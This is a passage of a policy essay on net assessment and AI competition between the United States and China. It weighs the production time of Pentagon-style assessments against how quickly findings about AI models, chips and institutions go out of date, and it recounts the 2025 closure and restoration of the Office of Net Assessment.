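Signposts help only an official who has a current assessment to compare them with, and a major assessment takes a long time to write. Suppose a team spends 18 months comparing American and Chinese AI models. It makes no predictions and accurately describes the models as they were when it collected the data. If better models come out in the second month, the official receives an assessment that has been out of date for more than a year. The team would have this problem even if everyone agreed on when AGI will arrive.

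### How long the Pentagon's assessments took

Outsiders have little direct evidence of how long Marshall's office spent on an assessment, because much of its work was secret. Eliot Cohen, a political scientist and former State Department official, wrote that some of the office's products went to only one or two readers (quoted in The New York Times, 2025). Marshall compared the job to writing a doctoral dissertation, which suggests that he expected it to take years.

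The office's output allows a rough estimate. By Michael Desch's count, it produced about 25 net assessments between late 1973 and the end of 2014, or one every 20 months. If the office had N assessments under way at a time, on average, then

average time per assessment = N × 20 months

Each assessment would have taken 20 months if the office worked on one at a time, or 40 months if it worked on two. Shortly before it closed in 2025, the office had about a dozen staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million, according to CNAS (2025), so it could probably work on more than one at a time. A reasonable guess is that a typical assessment took two to four years. The office also produced many smaller studies, which Desch did not count and presumably took less time.

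During the Cold War, a delay of that length did little harm. The ratio measuring the Warsaw Pact's lead in ground forces rose by only about 0.03 a year. An official who read the 1977 figure two years late would have thought the lead was 1.85 to 1 when it was about 1.91 to 1, and no sensible decision depended on the difference. The figures for AI change faster. The American share of new AI compute was no more than 63 percent in 2024 and reached 78 percent in the first half of 2026. An official with a two-year-old figure would still know which country was ahead but would badly underestimate the lead.

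At least one of the office's broader findings is still useful about 40 years later. Bracken reports that several of its studies in the 1980s identified Asia as an area of strategic competition, because countries there were acquiring longer-range weapons. At the time, the only immediate security problem in the region was on the Korean peninsula.

One success chosen by an admirer does not show how long findings typically stayed valid. A correct warning can also come too early to be very useful. An official who learned in 1985 that Asia would matter in 2020 could have started a long research programme or built alliances, but could not have known which missiles to defend against.

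Methods can outlast the data they were first used on. In the 1970s the office began a study of how military balances relate to what the public and political elites believe about them. The opinions of the 1970s soon went out of date, but in 2006 Bracken thought the study could still serve as a framework for understanding the war on terror.

### What changes in weeks and what takes years

The lead on Epoch AI's capabilities index changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median leader held the lead for about seven weeks. At that rate, the lead would change about 11 times during an 18-month study.

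AI tests also go out of date. FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest set of problems in the FrontierMath test, was saturated about 14 months after its launch, meaning that the best models solved nearly all the problems and their scores no longer showed which was better. This is a worse problem for an assessor than a change of leader because it requires finding a new test and working out how its scores relate to the old ones, rather than just adding a new model's score to the chart.

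Most of this turnover is noise for a net assessment of the United States and China, which compares countries rather than companies. While the lead on Epoch's index was changing every few weeks, China's lag was fairly stable at about six months. A March report on how far China was behind would still have been roughly right in June, even though its list of the best models would have been out of date.

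Other parts of the competition change even more slowly. Chip factories and power stations take most of a decade to have an effect, and the 2019 ban on selling EUV machines to China apparently took about four years to clearly hold SMIC back. An 18-month study of Chinese chipmaking that began in 2020 would have been finished in time to describe the ban's main effect as it developed.

Military organisations also take years to change. In 2006 Bracken described how the armed forces of China, India, Iran and Israel were reorganising as they adopted advanced technology, with infantry generals losing influence to civilian defence scientists. He expected the new bureaucracies to affect nuclear strategy as well as particular weapons, and complained that many studies of nuclear proliferation missed them by treating each government as a single rational actor. An assessor could have spent two years studying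 this shift and still finished before it was over.

The 2023 forum post on lessons from net assessment gives a Cold War example of how long an organisation's habits can last. RAND's analysts expected the Soviet Union to move its bombers to bases deep in the interior, along the Trans-Siberian Railway, which would have been harder for American aircraft to reach. They didn't consider that the Soviet Union might keep using vulnerable runways near its borders, built before it had longer-range aircraft. Analysts who had studied how the Soviet air force behaved might have done better, and their work would have stayed useful for years.

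The post adds that insights into the habits of a flexible, unpredictable rival may not last long, and that it is better to invest in reacting quickly to such a rival. China's AI industry could turn out to be this kind of rival in some respects. Beijing cannot build an advanced chip industry in a year, but it could order Chinese companies to pool the chips they already have. An assessment that described Chinese compute as scattered among many companies could then go out of date within months. An assessor should therefore ask how quickly a rival could end an asymmetry, as well as how long it has lasted.

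### How much of a finding's life remains

A simple rule connects the speed of the analysts to the speed of the competition. If a finding stays true for a certain time after the team collects its data, then

useful life = lifetime of the finding − time taken to produce it

A negative result means the finding expires before anyone can read it. The table applies the rule to three kinds of finding, and the ten-year lifetime is an invented figure.

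| Finding | Lifetime | Left after an 18-month study | Left after a 3-month study | Left after a 2-week study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which model leads | 7 weeks | Nothing | Nothing | 5 weeks |
| How models compare on a very hard test | 14 months | Nothing | 11 months | 13.5 months |
| A lasting difference between the countries | 10 years | 8.5 years | 9.75 years | Almost 10 years |

A study of model rankings that takes 18 months is out of date by the time it is delivered, but an equally long study of a difference that lasts ten years stays useful for another 8.5 years. Cutting the work to three months would make the rankings study useful on delivery, and would add only about 15 percent to the useful life of the ten-year finding.

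The rule covers only the time until the report reaches the official, who then needs more time to decide and act. Some decisions follow a yearly cycle. President Trump signed the defence policy act for 2026 on December 18, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. An assessor who finished in January 2026 would have had to wait most of a year for the next such act. Over that period, the lead on Epoch's index would typically change about seven times.

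The policy itself also takes time to work. A finding has to outlast the study and the response if the policy is to do any good while the finding is true:

time left for the policy to work = lifetime − production time − response time

Suppose an asymmetry in chipmaking will last ten years, the study takes 18 months, and restrictions on equipment take five years to affect Chinese AI. That leaves 3.5 years in which the restrictions can work. If the asymmetry lasts only four years, the study is still current for 2.5 years after it is finished. That is enough time for a restriction on chip sales, which affects Chinese models within a year or two, but too little for one on equipment. An assessment can therefore be up to date and still arrive too late for some of the policies it might support.

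All this assumes that the assessor can forecast how long a finding will last. Assessors already make this forecast when they call an asymmetry "enduring", but now they have to make it before the study begins, to decide how much time to spend. Overestimating is the worse error, because a team can return to a ten-year asymmetry it studied for only two weeks but cannot recover 18 months spent on a short-lived one.

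### Quick studies

Some very fast studies have been valuable. In 1940 British analysts examined fighter losses in the Battle of France in what Bracken calls the first operations research study. The project leader described it as "an impromptu two-hour study". Bracken says it led the British government to evacuate its army from the continent instead of reinforcing it.

One short study probably had less influence than that, since the German advance was a powerful reason to leave. Bracken's source for the two hours is a 1972 bulletin of the Canadian Operational Research Society, published more than 30 years after the event. The example still helps show when quick work is possible. The question was narrow, the decision was urgent, and the analysts could hardly have finished in two hours unless somebody had already recorded the losses.

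Herman Kahn's two junior analysts had little data and spent a couple of days studying how a nuclear war might end, but their work was useful because the question was so neglected. Short studies of some AGI questions may be useful for the same reason. In a week, a small team could probably learn something useful about how quickly Beijing could pool its companies' chips and what outsiders would notice if it did.

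Neither example shows that quick studies are usually right. An invented comparison shows when speed is worth some loss of accuracy. Suppose a slow study takes 18 months and has a 90 percent chance of describing the situation correctly as it was at the start. A quick one takes two weeks and has a 60 percent chance. If a true finding is equally likely to expire in any month, and m is its median lifetime, the chance that a study is still right on delivery is

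accuracy × 2^(−production time / m)

| Median lifetime of the finding | Slow study still right | Quick study still right |
|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | Under 0.1% | 49% |
| 14 months | 37% | 59% |
| 30 months | 59% | 59% |
| 10 years | 81% | 60% |

With these numbers, the quick study is better for anything with a median lifetime below two and a half years, and the slow study is better for the ten-year difference. The comparison somewhat understates the slow study's value, because analysts could revise it before delivering it. It also overstates the quick study's value if an official acts on a wrong answer that a longer study would have caught. RAND overestimated Soviet bombers in the 1950s because it was missing intelligence on them, which working faster would not have supplied.

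### Keeping the data and updating the assessment

Much of the work in a long study is finding figures and making them comparable. If someone collects those figures continuously, an assessor with a new question can start by interpreting them. The 2023 forum post recommends doing this for AI by tracking trends in chip production, the supply of skilled people, and the behaviour of leading companies and governments, and by defining each measure the same way from year to year.

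For AI, outside organisations such as Epoch AI already publish much of this data. Bracken would not regard that as a reason to leave the assessment to others. He compares net assessment to Wall Street, where investors have more or less the same information about companies but some make much more money from it. He also prefers simple models to complex ones, mainly because complex models hide how uncertain the relationships between their variables are. Simple models are quicker to update too. When a new figure for Huawei's output appears, an analyst can recalculate that output as a share of Nvidia's in a minute.

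Many data series about AI don't stay useful for long. Marshall's analysts could use one weighted count of firepower for both 1965 and 1977, but tests such as FrontierMath Tier 4 and METR's tasks soon become too easy. Epoch's index partly solves this by combining many tests, so new ones can take over when old ones stop being informative. Series about physical things last longer. The share of SMIC's chips that work will mean much the same in 2032 as it does now, although factories will make more advanced chips by then.

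An assessor can also write a long baseline study once and then update the parts that change. The official's information is oldest just before a new update appears, when its age is

oldest information = time between updates + time to write one

If the team begins an update every three months and takes two weeks to write it, the official's information is never more than about 15 weeks old. That is recent enough to track chip production, power supply and the gap between American and Chinese models. Tracking which model leads would require an update at least every five weeks, and a net assessor could reasonably leave that to the public rankings.

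Unlike a fresh study, an update inherits the assumptions of the baseline. Suppose the baseline treats public models as a fair guide to national capability, and American companies then start keeping their best models to themselves. The team could publish accurate updates for years while the comparison became less and less meaningful. The baseline therefore needs its own signposts, and the team has to rewrite the baseline when a signpost shows that an important assumption has failed.

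### Using AI to write the assessment

AI could speed up the analysts too. Models can search, translate and summarise documents far faster than people, which matters in a competition where many of the sources are in Chinese. The gain depends on how much of the work is of this kind. Suppose an 18-month assessment needs 12 months of reading, calculating and drafting and six months of argument and checking. If AI makes the first part ten times as fast, the assessment takes about seven months, and even if the first part took no time, it would still take six.

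An American assessor who used an AI model to judge the competition would also be relying on a product of that competition. Anthropic, for example, sells Claude and wants the government to tighten chip controls on China. This is a good reason for people to make the final judgments and check them against sources that the model did not select, though it is not evidence that Claude's answers are slanted. Secrecy is another obstacle, since an office that works with classified intelligence can use only systems cleared to handle it.

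If AI speeds up the analysts, it will probably speed up AI research too, because better models help to build their successors. Suppose a finding about AI lasts eight years, the study takes 18 months, and the policy it supports needs five years to take effect. The policy then has 1.5 years to be useful before the finding expires. If research and analysis both become twice as fast, the finding lasts four years and the study takes nine months, but a policy that involves building a power station still needs five years. It would take effect 1.75 years after the finding had expired. Faster analysis cannot fix this, because the policy alone takes longer than the finding lasts. The official would need policies that work sooner, or ones based on parts of the competition that change more slowly, such as the number of engineers each country trains.

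### Speed and politics

The 2023 forum post mostly defends slow work. It argues that large organisations concentrate on whatever produces quick feedback, so long-term analysis is valuable partly because it is rare. But it concedes that AI changes extremely quickly, and that analysts need faster ways to form a view that takes everything important into account.

They also warn that this could make the analysis more political. The closer analysts come to advising on immediate decisions, the more they compete with others for influence. A study of Chinese engineering education that looks twenty years ahead threatens few people's plans. An update on Huawei's output that arrives a week before the president decides on chip exports will help one side of the argument and hurt the other, so both sides will have reason to pressure the analysts.

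Analysts can limit this danger. They could publish updates on dates fixed long in advance, as statistical agencies do, so that no official can ask for one at a convenient moment. They could also state beforehand which figures each update will contain. Marshall's separation of diagnosis from advice would help as well, because analysts can report how much Huawei produced without saying whether to restrict its suppliers.

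Keeping urgent work from displacing the long baseline is harder. Bracken quotes the economist Herbert Simon: "Short term thinking drives out long term strategy, every time." Bracken also warns of a "tyranny of small decisions", in which choices that each look reasonable at the time add up to disaster, and his example is British policy towards Hitler in the 1930s. A dozen analysts who must update their superiors every month may never find 18 months to work on a baseline. An office that wants both updates and a baseline would probably need separate teams.

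### The closure of the Pentagon's office

A slow assessment also needs an institution that lasts long enough to finish it. On March 13, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered in a memo that the Office of Net Assessment be closed, all its employees reassigned and related contracts cancelled (Breaking Defense, *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists*, 2025). *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment* (Bertuca, 2025) reports that the Pentagon intended to rebuild the office to fit its strategic priorities, and that its spokesman said the decision would direct resources to the "most pressing" challenges.

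The way the office worked made it an easy target. The New York Times reports that it often took on risky research that others in the Pentagon were unlikely to attempt, and that the military sometimes got no tangible or immediate results. An official who judges such an office by its results from the past year will usually find little to defend.

*Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* (2025), a commentary from the Singapore research institute RSIS, argued that closing the office shifted the Pentagon's attention to short-term priorities and could strengthen China in a future confrontation. The first claim fits the Pentagon's explanation. The second is much harder to support, since the office had only about a dozen staff and nobody can show what their next studies would have changed.

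Hegseth restored the office in October 2025, about seven months later, with lower status and a smaller budget. Official records do not make its present position clear. The Office of the Secretary of War Historical Office's *Department of Defense Key Officials* (2026), which is current to July 2026, lists both the office and the post of director as disestablished. It does not mention a restoration or name a director of net assessment among current officials. The list covers mainly senior leaders, so the head of the smaller office may be too junior to appear. If so, the director is no longer a principal adviser to the secretary.

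Seven months is short compared with the ten years a finding might hold, and the interruption probably did more harm to the office's expertise than to its timetable. According to the Office of the Secretary of War Historical Office, only two permanent directors led the office in more than 51 years, Marshall until January 2015 and James Baker from May 2015 until the closure. Marshall wrote down so little about how to make an assessment that new analysts had to learn from experienced ones. Analysts in a rebuilt office can reread the old reports, but if the experienced staff have not returned, they will have to rediscover how their predecessors reached their judgments. Some of the missing data also cannot be recovered. An analyst can reconstruct chip sales for the summer of 2025 from company accounts, but cannot go back and interview Chinese officials or American engineers about what they expected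 at the time.
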